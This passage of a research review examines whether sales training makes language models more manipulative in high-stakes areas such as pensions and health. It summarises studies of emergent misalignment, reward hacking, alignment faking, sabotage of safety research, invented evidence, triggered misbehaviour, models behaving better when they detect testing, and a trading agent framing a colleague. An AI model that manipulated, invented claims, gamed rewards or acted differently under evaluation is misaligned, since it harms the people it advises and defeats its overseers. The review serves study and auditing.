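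One test did involve a different audience. The models rewrote a company's tweet for one of its accounts in another country, and the tweet-trained judge compared the results. The trained Vicuna did far better than the original. But judging by its ratings, it would beat GPT-4o only about 35 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent across the writing tests as a whole. Some of its skill may have been knowledge of particular audiences.

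The results by topic are weak evidence for a similar conclusion. The trained model won nearly 80 percent of its contests against GPT models on new retail products, online sales and product launches. GPT-4o matched or slightly beat it on market analysis, the growth of social media platforms and technology in fashion. Win rates against other models don't show how much the training improved Vicuna on each topic, and GPT-4o may just be better at writing about market analysis. Even the least retail-like topics came from company tweets, which are very different from a conversation about chemotherapy.

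In one version of the training, Vicuna first wrote explanations of why one tweet had done better than another, and the team added these to 30,000 training examples. The explanations made little difference on the original tasks but improved most of the transfer scores, with accuracy on blog views rising from 61.7 to 68.8 percent. If the same holds for persuasion itself, a supplier that trains its model on reasons why messages sell would give it a skill that transfers better than it would from training on the messages alone. The explanations that the headline study used to limit clickbait would then also help persuasive skill transfer.

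### Training on arguments and testing on people

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) measured whether people changed their minds. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Each participant read texts about ten political questions, such as whether to expand the Supreme Court and whether to keep the penny in circulation, and gave an opinion before and after each text. The AI-written texts used the participant's age, politics, personal values and other details.

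| What participants read | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| A neutral text | 0.056 |
| A text by GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| A text by a Llama model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model after further training on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference training as well | 0.185 |

The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 from which another developer had removed most refusals. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they used the conspiracy websites to make it comply.

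Training on persuasive arguments raised the average change by 0.30 standard deviations ($d = 0.30$). At this effect size, a random reader of the argument-trained model's texts would move further than a random reader of the conspiracy-trained model's about 58 percent of the time. The difference was largest among people with low initial agreement and nearly disappeared among those with high initial agreement.

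The training arguments came from the same Anthropic study that Singh and colleagues used. According to *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), that collection covers 56 claims and avoids the most polarised debates. Dalmiere and colleagues therefore trained the model on one set of opinions and tested it on a more divisive set. This is some evidence that skill at arguing transfers from one opinion to another, but weak evidence about sales training, because the model never learned from a customer's decision.

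The comparison also has no group that read texts Llama wrote before the conspiracy training. That training used cut-off web pages as examples, which may have damaged the model's writing, and the persuasive arguments may have partly repaired it. GPT-4's result is also odd. It did no better than a neutral text, even with a persuasive prompt and the reader's profile, although it persuaded people in the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran. Some of the gain may also have come from lies. Chang and colleagues removed 280 deliberately deceptive arguments from the collection before using it, while Dalmiere and colleagues describe no such step.

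The last stage is the one most like commercial training. It used pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had moved its reader more than two points further than the other, and trained the model to prefer the winner. Javo's developers used pairs of sales messages in much the same way. This stage added only 0.03 standard deviations, which sounds reassuring. But with about 167 people in each group, the smallest effect that the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting was

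$$d_{\min} = (1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{167}} \approx 0.31$$

The effect of preference training plausibly lies between about −0.18 and 0.24, so the gain could be up to about 80% of the 0.30 from the previous stage. Dalmiere and colleagues warn that failing to find a difference doesn't establish that the two models are equally persuasive. They also drew the training pairs from the same arguments as the previous stage, so there may have been little left to learn.

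### Practice with simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning can improve persuasion too, at least when the listener is another model. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small Llama model to argue for claims from four collections of debates. The reward was how far the arguments moved another Llama model's stated position towards the claim, on a scale from 1 to 7. Training raised the average movement from 0.21 to 0.38 points over three rounds of argument, but only from about zero to 0.03 with one round, so nearly all the benefit came from being able to reply.

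The improvement carried over to listeners that the model had never practised on. With a Mistral model as the listener, the movement rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 points, and with a Qwen model from 0.80 to 0.87. Cheng and You did not test transfer between subjects, since the subjects in training and testing came from the same four collections. Training mattered much less than the choice of model. DeepSeek-R1 moved the original listener by 1.27 points without any of this training.

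Bayesian persuasion, the economic theory behind their study, gives a reason to expect some transfer between subjects. It deals with someone who controls what information another person receives. Suppose a sofa suits 30 percent of the people who look at it, and shoppers buy only if they think it has at least a 50 percent chance of suiting them. Nobody buys without advice, and 30 percent buy with perfect advice. Now suppose the retailer offers a quiz that recommends the sofa to everyone it suits and to three in seven of the people it doesn't. The quiz recommends the sofa to 60 percent of shoppers, and all of them buy because it suits exactly half of them.

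The quiz doubles sales compared with perfect advice, even if the shoppers know exactly how it works. The arithmetic would be the same for a quiz about pension funds, so a model that learned how to choose what to reveal could apply the skill to any subject it knew enough about. Cheng and You found that the models in their tests relied mostly on evidence, credibility and the likely impact of a choice, which are useful in almost any argument. Only a test on another subject can show whether training on sales teaches a model to choose what to reveal, or only which features of a sofa people like.

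Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, came close to such a test. They trained a small Qwen model to persuade simulated people in health care, financial advice, workplaces, education and personal relationships. After every reply, they measured whether the simulated person had become more open to the proposal, and rewarded the model for the improvement. The trained model won full agreement in 52.5 percent of new scenarios, compared with 25.8 percent for the best model without the training. The training scenarios covered the same range of subjects as the test, and the transfer they report is again to new listeners. Leaving financial advice out of the training and then testing only on financial advice would test whether the skill transfers between subjects.

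### From insurance to travel

*PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. It describes a system designed to be better at selling insurance, built from 1,931 conversations about car insurance that were mostly written by GPT-4o and checked by people. Several small models identify the customer's intention, mood and important terms, and suggest a persuasive strategy. Another model learns which of these suggestions to use, and another writes the reply. The researchers then tested the system on a separate collection of conversations in which people negotiate over travel.

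With Llama as the underlying model, an AI judge's average score rose from 2.86 without training to 3.95 with the full system for the insurance replies, and from 2.41 to 2.79 for the travel replies. The gain on travel was about a third of the gain on insurance, and the proportion was almost the same with another model, Phi-3. Kirti and colleagues conclude that the system learned patterns of persuasion that don't depend on the subject.

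That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. No customers took part, and the scores measure only how good a reply looks to an AI judge or how closely it resembles a reference reply. The results also conflict across these measures. For Llama on travel, the full system's replies were less similar in meaning to the reference replies than those from ordinary fine-tuning (0.536 compared with 0.552). The description of the results doesn't make clear whether any part of the system was trained on travel conversations. Negotiating over a holiday is also still commercial, so the test doesn't show whether the skill transfers outside commerce.

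| Study | What the model trained on | What the test covered | How the researchers measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Likes on company tweets | Societal issues, captions and blogs | Accuracy in predicting real people's reactions |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Arguments about opinions | Political questions | Change in real people's opinions |
| Cheng and You | Debates | Other debates from the same collections | Change in a simulated listener's opinion |
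| Liu and colleagues | Scenarios in five areas | New scenarios in those areas | Agreement by a simulated listener |
| Kirti and colleagues | Insurance sales conversations | Travel negotiations | An AI judge and similarity to reference replies |

El and Zou trained models on sales pitches and tested the writing on people, but only with product descriptions. No study in the table combines commercial training, a high-stakes subject and a measured change in real people. These experiments therefore don't show whether marketing builds a general skill of persuasion.

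### Differences between finance, politics and health

In Google DeepMind's experiments, the same model was persuasive on some subjects and not on others, which might seem to count against transfer. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro or, in the control group, read a set of cards arguing for one side. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two fictional food supplements. They could then back their choice by giving up or staking part of a bonus, and they believed real money was at stake until the researchers explained the experiment.

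Gemini had its largest effects in finance, smaller ones in public policy and the smallest in health. In one health comparison, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results also varied by country. When the researchers compared India with Britain or the United States on each measure, 22 of 24 comparisons showed a significant difference.

The studies also compared two prompts. Both gave Gemini the same kind of hidden goal, but only the first told it to manipulate, using particular tactics. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where 30.3 percent of responses contained manipulative wording with the first prompt and 8.8 percent with the second. Yet the two prompts did not differ significantly on any measure of changed beliefs or actions about policy. In finance and health, the first prompt did better on some measures,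 but not consistently.

Participants changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more often when it attacked other groups. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting. Counting a model's manipulative phrases after sales training can't replace measuring its effect on people.

None of this shows that gains from training stay in one subject, because DeepMind never varied the training. The studies measure how persuasive a single model is on different subjects. Transfer concerns how much each of those levels changes when the model gets more training. Suppose a model moves people by the following number of points on a 100-point scale:

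| | Finance | Policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sales training | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| After, if the gain transfers fully | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| After, if the gain appears only in finance | 14 | 8 | 3 |

Every subject gains two points between the first row and the second, so the differences between subjects stay the same. DeepMind's results correspond only to the first row. The differences may not come from the model itself. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards made it repetitive on health. They also found that the health cards were unusually persuasive, which left the model less room to improve on them.

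The studies are still a good reason to test a deployment on its own subject and in its own country. A supplier that tests its model on British savers can't use the result to predict how the model will affect Indian patients, whatever it was trained on.

### How to measure transfer

A direct test needs at least three versions of one model: the original, a version trained on sales, and a version trained on the high-stakes subject itself. Suppose the subject is pensions. Participants say how they would divide their savings between two fictional funds, talk to one of the three models, and then answer again. Every model gets the same prompt, which asks it to argue for the same fund. Let $m_0$, $m_{\text{sales}}$ and $m_{\text{target}}$ be the average shifts produced by the original, the sales-trained model and the pension-trained model. The transfer ratio is

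$$T = \frac{m_{\text{sales}} - m_0}{m_{\text{target}} - m_0}$$

If the average shifts are 6, 7 and 10 points, sales training added one point and pension training added four. The transfer ratio is 25 percent, because training on sofas gave a quarter of the benefit of training on pensions.

The pension-trained version is realistic, since Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that training models to persuade made them up to 51 percent more persuasive on political issues. The test should use the same training method and the same amount of data for both subjects. Otherwise, a low ratio might only mean that the pension data was better.

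The ratio can mislead on its own, so anyone reporting it should also give the gain in points. If pension training adds only a fifth of a point, a ratio of 100 percent is nothing to worry about, and such a small denominator makes the ratio unstable. But a ratio of 25 percent may matter a good deal if millions of people use the model.

Three more features would make the result easier to interpret:

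- **A version trained on shuffled sales records.** It sees the same shop conversations, but with the sales outcomes assigned at random. If it also moves people by 7 points, the extra point comes from practice at conversation, and changing the reward would not remove it.
- **A test in the shop.** The sales-trained model has to sell more sofas than the original. If it doesn't, its failure to sell pensions says nothing about transfer.
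- **Several training runs.** Two runs on the same data can produce noticeably different models. Ten thousand participants can establish that one sales-trained model is more persuasive than the original, but not that sales training usually has this effect.

The researchers should also check whether the models' claims are accurate, because a better explanation of fees would raise $m_{\text{sales}}$ just as a false warning would, but only the false warning is manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so if persuasion rises, accuracy may have fallen.

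### How many people the test needs

Small shifts are hard to detect because people's answers vary so much. If the individual shifts have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the test has to detect a difference of $\delta$ between two groups, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the standard deviation is 25 points, detecting the one-point gain from sales training takes $2 \times 7.84 \times 625 = 9{,}800$ people in each group. As in the audit of manipulative messages, this sample size gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

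| Gain to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 4 points, as from pension training | 610 |
| 2 points | 2,450 |
| 1 point, as from sales training | 9,800 |
| Half a point | 39,200 |

A test with groups the size of those in Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7.7 points or more, so it would probably miss the effects of both sales training and pension training. Even with 9,800 people per group, an estimated ratio of 25 percent would have a plausible range of about 9 to 41 percent. An experiment of that size is possible, though, since Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 participants in total.

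Researchers could get by with fewer people by asking each one about several decisions. Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each person's change over ten questions, which cancels out some of the noise. If a person's shifts on different questions have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average over $k$ questions is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

With ten questions and a correlation of 0.1, the number needed falls from 9,800 to about 1,900 per group. All ten would have to be about pensions, because averaging over pensions, vaccines and sofas would hide the difference the experiment is meant to detect.

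As a cheaper first check, a supplier can have the original and the sales-trained model write about the same pension decision, and ask people which text they find more convincing. Detecting a 53 percent preference for the trained model takes about 2,200 comparisons, each by a different person. This would show whether the training had changed the model's writing outside sales in a way people notice, but not whether anyone would move their savings. In the Facebook experiment with tailored ads, the versions people preferred in a survey did no better in practice.

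A pension adviser wanting to rent the model could ask for both versions and test them on pensions. With about 600 customers in each group, the test would probably detect a gain in persuasiveness from sales training as large as the one training on pensions would produce. It would usually miss a gain a quarter of that size, so finding "no significant difference" would not justify telling customers that the model's training in furniture sales has no effect on them.

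## Test whether the readiness to manipulate transfers too

Sales training could make a model more likely to frighten a saver into a decision even if it made the model no better at selling pensions. Readiness to manipulate may transfer more easily than skill because it depends less on knowledge of the subject. Most models can already write a guilt trip when asked. Training that makes a model write them unasked in one setting might make it do so in others without teaching it anything new.

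### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The evidence that bad habits can spread in this way comes mainly from programming. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code and not mentioning the security holes. The trained model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

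The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, but only 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code, but with users asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the insecure code was unchanged in the second control, the spread of misalignment seems to depend on whether the behaviour implies that the assistant is helping the user or harming them without saying so.

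Some commercial uses resemble that second control. For example, an advertiser who asks Meta's tool for a punchier ad is requesting persuasion. But if the furniture assistant learns to rush a shopper who only asked whether a sofa will fit, it is closer to the model that wrote insecure code, because the shopper didn't ask to be persuaded.

### Models that learn to cheat

Companies rarely train a model on deliberately harmful answers, but they often train it on a flawed reward. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model gets a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. If the retailer rewards its assistant for sales counted on the day of the order, the assistant might learn to suggest that undecided shoppers order three sofas and return two.

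Carson Denison and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained to game the scoring of some tasks could extend this behavior to cases outside their training. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, trained models on examples of an assistant gaming the scoring of harmless tasks. Schreiber and Goldstein cite it as evidence that reward hacking can cause emergent misalignment even when the training data contains nothing harmful, though the effect was weak or absent in the two Qwen models.

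In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more realistic case. Its researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through extra training documents, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

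Other teams have reproduced parts of this. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. Misalignment rose with cheating, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got four open models to cheat, but wider misalignment varied a great deal between models and tests. In one test, a trading assistant could gain a bigger role by fabricating a compliance violation against a human colleague. One trained model did this 65 percent of the time but averaged 12.8 percent across all the tests.

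*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored zero on the main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This milder result may be the more useful one for judging a sales assistant. The retailer has little reason to fear that its assistant will praise dictators, but the assistant could become less honest in ways that a test for extreme answers would not detect.

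### The character explanation

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever character makes the training examples more likely. A character shapes behaviour on many subjects, so strengthening it also changes the model's answers on subjects outside the training examples.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the furniture assistant's messages could come from an honest adviser, who warns of low stock in 10 percent of messages, or a pushy seller, who does so in 40 percent. Each warning in the training data multiplies the odds in favour of the pushy seller by $0.4/0.1 = 4$. Each message without a warning multiplies them by $0.6/0.9 = 2/3$. If a share $w$ of the messages contain warnings, the average change in the logarithm of the odds is

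$$w\ln 4 + (1-w)\ln\tfrac{2}{3}$$

This is positive when $w$ is above about 23 percent. Below that, the training favours the honest adviser, even though some messages apply pressure. The same reasoning explains the teaching control, where a user asks for insecure code. A helpful assistant and a malicious one would both write it, so the example hardly favours either.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared the features before and after training the model on bad advice. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", normally responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. This is better evidence than a correlation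 because the researchers changed the feature directly. Several other features with similar effects represented sarcasm, so the character is not always immoral.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on answers about one subject, such as car maintenance, written in an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character. The character also appeared on other subjects, with sycophancy and hallucination carrying over more strongly than evil. Training on merely wrong advice produced almost no malice in these models, although it had produced plenty in OpenAI's much larger model. The comparison between evil answers and wrong advice makes the character explanation look somewhat stronger than it is, because the evil answers show malice openly and the models may just have copied it.

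Some evidence also suggests that a model's readiness to manipulate is not stable across settings. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared leading models in several settings and found that a model's rank in one did not predict its rank in another. A model that manipulates in negotiations may therefore be honest when giving advice, and training could change its behavior in one setting without changing it in the other.

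### Training a model to persuade

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on real sales, clicks or engagement and then measures its honesty on unrelated tasks. The closest comes from Microsoft Research and Princeton. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to play the prosecutor in criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented evidence. Another model played a juror and reported its belief in conviction, $\mu$, from 0 to 1, after each of three rounds. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was the change in that belief:

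$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0$$

The reward did not depend on honesty. With a juror who started at 0.1, the smaller model's average gain rose from 0.49 to 0.86 over 100 training steps. Its invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. After training against sceptical jurors, nearly every case contained invented evidence, compared with 73 percent after training against neutral ones. A sales assistant trained mainly on hesitant customers might develop in the same way.

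The researchers then tested the trained models in two settings that were not in the training. In one, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist persuades a patient to change their diet. Invented claims increased substantially in both, and more than doubled for the larger model. This is direct evidence that rewarding a model for persuasion can make it less honest on other subjects, including health.

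The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the work on insecure code. In both new settings, the model's task was still to persuade someone, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a patient asked a plain question. The same model also played the juror and judged which claims were invented, and no people took part.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, studied user satisfaction instead. They had Llama-3.1-8B act as a therapist for simulated users, trained it on the conversations those users rated highest, and measured deception in separate tests. Some users were "biased", meaning they wanted approval for something harmful.

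| Share of biased users | Deception rate after training on the top-rated conversations |
|---|---|
| No training | 26.9% |
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that 10 percent of biased users is enough to make the model noticeably more deceptive. But the fair comparison is with the model trained only on benign users, and the result differs from that by just 2.6 points. The percentages imply about 180 test cases, so chance could produce a difference of up to about 9 points in either direction. The upward trend across the rows is more convincing than any single row. It suggests that feedback from people who reward bad advice can reduce honesty elsewhere, but not that a small minority of them is enough to do so.

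### How closely sales training resembles these cases

Commercial data usually has a much lower share of bad examples than the data Betley and colleagues used, where every example contained insecure code. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, broad misalignment appeared at 25 percent bad health advice but not until 75 percent insecure code. In the invented furniture example, misleading messages begin at 5 percent, well below either figure. Lower shares may still affect honesty. Hu and colleagues found that adding 1 percent bad medical advice to otherwise ordinary training data cut one model's honesty score by about a quarter and another's by only 8 percent. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature grow stronger at 5 percent bad data, even though their behavioural test showed no misalignment at that level.

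Misalignment can still spread when the bad examples in training are hard to spot. In OpenAI's experiments, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, some of which was so absurd that the model learned to be satirical. But subtly wrong advice can still do serious harm. A subtly wrong answer about medication can injure someone, while a false low-stock warning may only rush them into buying a sofa. Nobody has measured how much less misalignment spreads when the wrongdoing is milder.

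The subject of the training data also affects how often models become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs. But all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, partly because the test included questions about safety and harm. The insecure-code result therefore gives companies that use smaller models little reassurance. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite another team that found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B, the model Javo's developers started from, after training on insecure code, but about 42 percent after training on medical advice. In their own tests, models became untruthful more often than they became broadly misaligned. If behaviour closest to the training changes first, a sales-trained model should become pushier in other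 kinds of selling, such as pensions, well before it shows any general malice.

Another difference is whether the model can tell that it is deceiving anyone. The furniture assistant may have no access to stock records, in which case "only two left" is a guess that led to a sale. On the character explanation, a careless guess should strengthen a dishonest character less than a deliberate lie would. The Old Bailey experiment suggests that training can blur this distinction. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true. Later versions were worse at recognising that the same claims were invented, and all versions did worse when they answered in the role of prosecutor. An invented deadline is just as bad for a saver if the model believes it.

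Commercial developers also mix in ordinary safety training, as Javo's did with its examples of limits. This makes broad misalignment less likely in everyday use, but the bad behaviour can persist in particular situations.

### Misalignment that appears only in familiar settings

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest of which were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

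They found the same pattern with insecure code. A model trained on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent helpful conversation gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the instructions asked for answers in a code-like format, 22.3 percent were misaligned. In terms of the earlier calculation, the model can learn different characters for different situations, such as being honest in general but malicious when the prompt resembles code.

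A model trained to sell might manipulate people only when a conversation looks like selling. A clinic that uses the model to explain test results might see no change in its behavior. But a pension adviser who writes "You are a friendly sales assistant" in the prompt could bring back the habits the model learned selling furniture.

### Remedies and their results

Several teams have tried to keep a narrow habit from spreading. In one method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable or requested, then remove that instruction before release. This works on the same principle as the teaching control. Another method changes the model's internal activity as it runs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested this on a Llama model that had become misaligned after training on risky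 financial advice.

| Remedy | Best measured result | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training early | Schreiber and Goldstein avoided misalignment from insecure code in 5 of 7 affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill | With medical advice, they could never do this without losing more of the skill |
| Train in smaller steps | GPT-4o lost 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill | About a quarter of the misalignment |
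| Mix in helpful conversations | Dubiński and colleagues kept GPT-4o below 0.4% on ordinary questions, even with 90% insecure code | 25% when the prompt resembled code |
| Train on good examples afterwards | Wang and colleagues cut misalignment to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code | In a similar test by Dubiński and colleagues, 0.41% near code after 10,000 helpful conversations |
| Say that the behaviour is acceptable | Jose and Stastny's cheating models scored about the same as models that never cheated | Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit |
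| Steer the model towards honesty | Its honesty score rose from 46% to as much as 79% | At least 21% of answers were still misaligned, down from 41% |

Preparing the model in advance has worked less well. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model agreed with the documents, even when challenged, but once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than an unprepared model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added reassuring material about AI much earlier, in pretraining, but this didn't protect models from the effects of later training on bad advice either.

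Inoculation prompting has a weakness that matters for commercial use. Dubiński and colleagues found that the training instruction could bring back the bad behaviour, and so could harmless instructions that resembled it. In one experiment, they trained a model to adopt a hidden persona under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" later brought out the persona in some versions of the model. If the retailer trains its assistant with a note that pressure is welcome, a later note forbidding pressure might bring it out instead. The risk was lower, but not zero, when GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's. The retailer's assistant also learns from its own answers in its weekly update, while Javo learned from existing conversations.

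Changing the reward is a more direct remedy, because it removes the reason for the habit. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining instructions that listed acceptable tactics, a small amount of training on honest examples, and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Their small models then balanced the two about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Teaching the models to recognise invented claims did not reliably make them more honest. A retailer could apply the penalty to any claim about stock, prices or deadlines that its records don't support.

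### A before-and-after test for the retailer

The retailer should compare three models: the original, the sales-trained version, and the version trained on shuffled sales records from the test of persuasive skill. The shuffled version controls for the slight weakening of safety training that any fine-tuning can cause. The retailer should also repeat the training runs, because three of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models became misaligned in one run but not in the other.

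The tasks should have nothing to do with furniture. Each should give the model a reason to manipulate, without any instruction to do so, and should include facts that a checker can verify:

- A saver asks whether to move a pension this week. The provider earns a fee on transfers, and its documents show that there is no deadline.
- A patient wants time to think about an optional treatment. The clinic's notes mention a common side effect and a target for bookings.
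- A subscriber asks how to cancel. The instructions are simple, and the company wants to keep its customers.
- A manager asks the model to summarise its own mistakes, and says that a poor record will lead to its replacement.

The retailer should run every task with no special prompt, and again with prompts that resemble the sales training. One should be the retailer's own prompt with "sofas" replaced by "pensions" or "treatments". Another should include an instruction not to pressure anyone, in case that increases the pressure instead. The test questions should also match real shoppers' messages in length, spelling and layout.

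A checker then counts false claims, invented urgency, appeals to guilt and important omissions. Akbulut and colleagues also counted such tactics separately from measuring whether people changed their minds. When a reply contains a false claim, the tester should ask the same model, in a new conversation with the same documents, whether the claim is true. If the model answers correctly, it had the information and misused it, so better access to records won't fix the problem.

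Detecting a rise from 1 to 3 percent takes about 760 replies from each model for each combination of task and prompt, by the formula used earlier for auditing messages. Four tasks and five prompts make 20 combinations, so testing three models takes about 46,000 replies. A model can write these cheaply, and another can mark most of them. With 20 comparisons, chance would produce about one false alarm, so the retailer should recheck any worrying result with new replies before acting on it.

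### How the test could give a false all-clear

The most likely cause is that test prompts lack the cue that triggers the behavior. Suppose an auditor had tested the model trained on fish recipes with 20 prompts, only one of which mentioned fishing. If that prompt had a rate of 8.7 percent and the others had a rate of zero, the average would be about 0.4 percent, which looks like noise. The retailer should therefore report each combination of task and prompt separately. Tests of general ability would also miss the problem. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, models that had become less honest did about as well as before in mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

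The model may also behave better because it detects a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models were more likely to think they were being evaluated when a prompt sounded like it came from an AI researcher, even if they had been told they were helping real users. Fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to such cues. Sales training might do the same if shoppers reward agreement, which would make the trained model harder to test than the original.

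A comparison can also hide a problem that both models share. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every stage of training in fully open models and found that most of it came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, before any training on people's preferences. If the original model already flatters savers into bad decisions, the sales-trained model can do the same harm without showing any increase. The retailer should therefore report each model's rate as well as the difference between them.

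The shuffled model is a poor control if the logs came from a pushy assistant, because it learns from the same messages and may pick up the same tone regardless of the sales labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports something similar in a real training process, where a model acquired another model's sycophancy from preference data that looked harmless. If the sales-trained and shuffled models are equally manipulative and the original model is not, the training data caused the manipulation rather than the reward, and the supplier still shouldn't rent out either model.

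A pension adviser who rents the sales-trained model should repeat the test with the exact prompt and documents the model will use with clients, and again whenever either changes. The supplier can't do this in advance because it doesn't know which words in a future renter's prompt will resemble those in the furniture shop's.

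## Estimate what commercial training adds where the stakes are high

Suppose the pension adviser's test shows that sales training made the rented model one point more persuasive about pensions. How much that matters depends on which model the adviser would use instead. If the sales-trained model moves clients by 7 points and a leading general chatbot moves them by 10, switching to the chatbot would influence clients more, even though nobody trained it to sell.

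The effect that sales training adds for the average person in a given setting is roughly

$$A = e\,(m_{\text{sales}} - m_{\text{alt}})$$

where $e$ is the share of people who actually have a conversation with the model, $m_{\text{sales}}$ is the average shift it causes among them, and $m_{\text{alt}}$ is the shift that the likely alternative would cause. The transfer test compared the sales-trained model with its own earlier version, but a campaign or a pension adviser can choose from the whole market. Persuasive skill could therefore transfer completely and still add nothing.

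### How persuasive general models already are

The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model or a person without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

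| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | How much further the models moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned more the closer their results came to the models'. The coaching gave them another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but it didn't clearly make them more persuasive.

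The models normally replied almost instantly with about 300 words. They did lose their lead, tying with the coached debaters, when the researchers limited their replies to about 50 words and delayed them by a minute and a half. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

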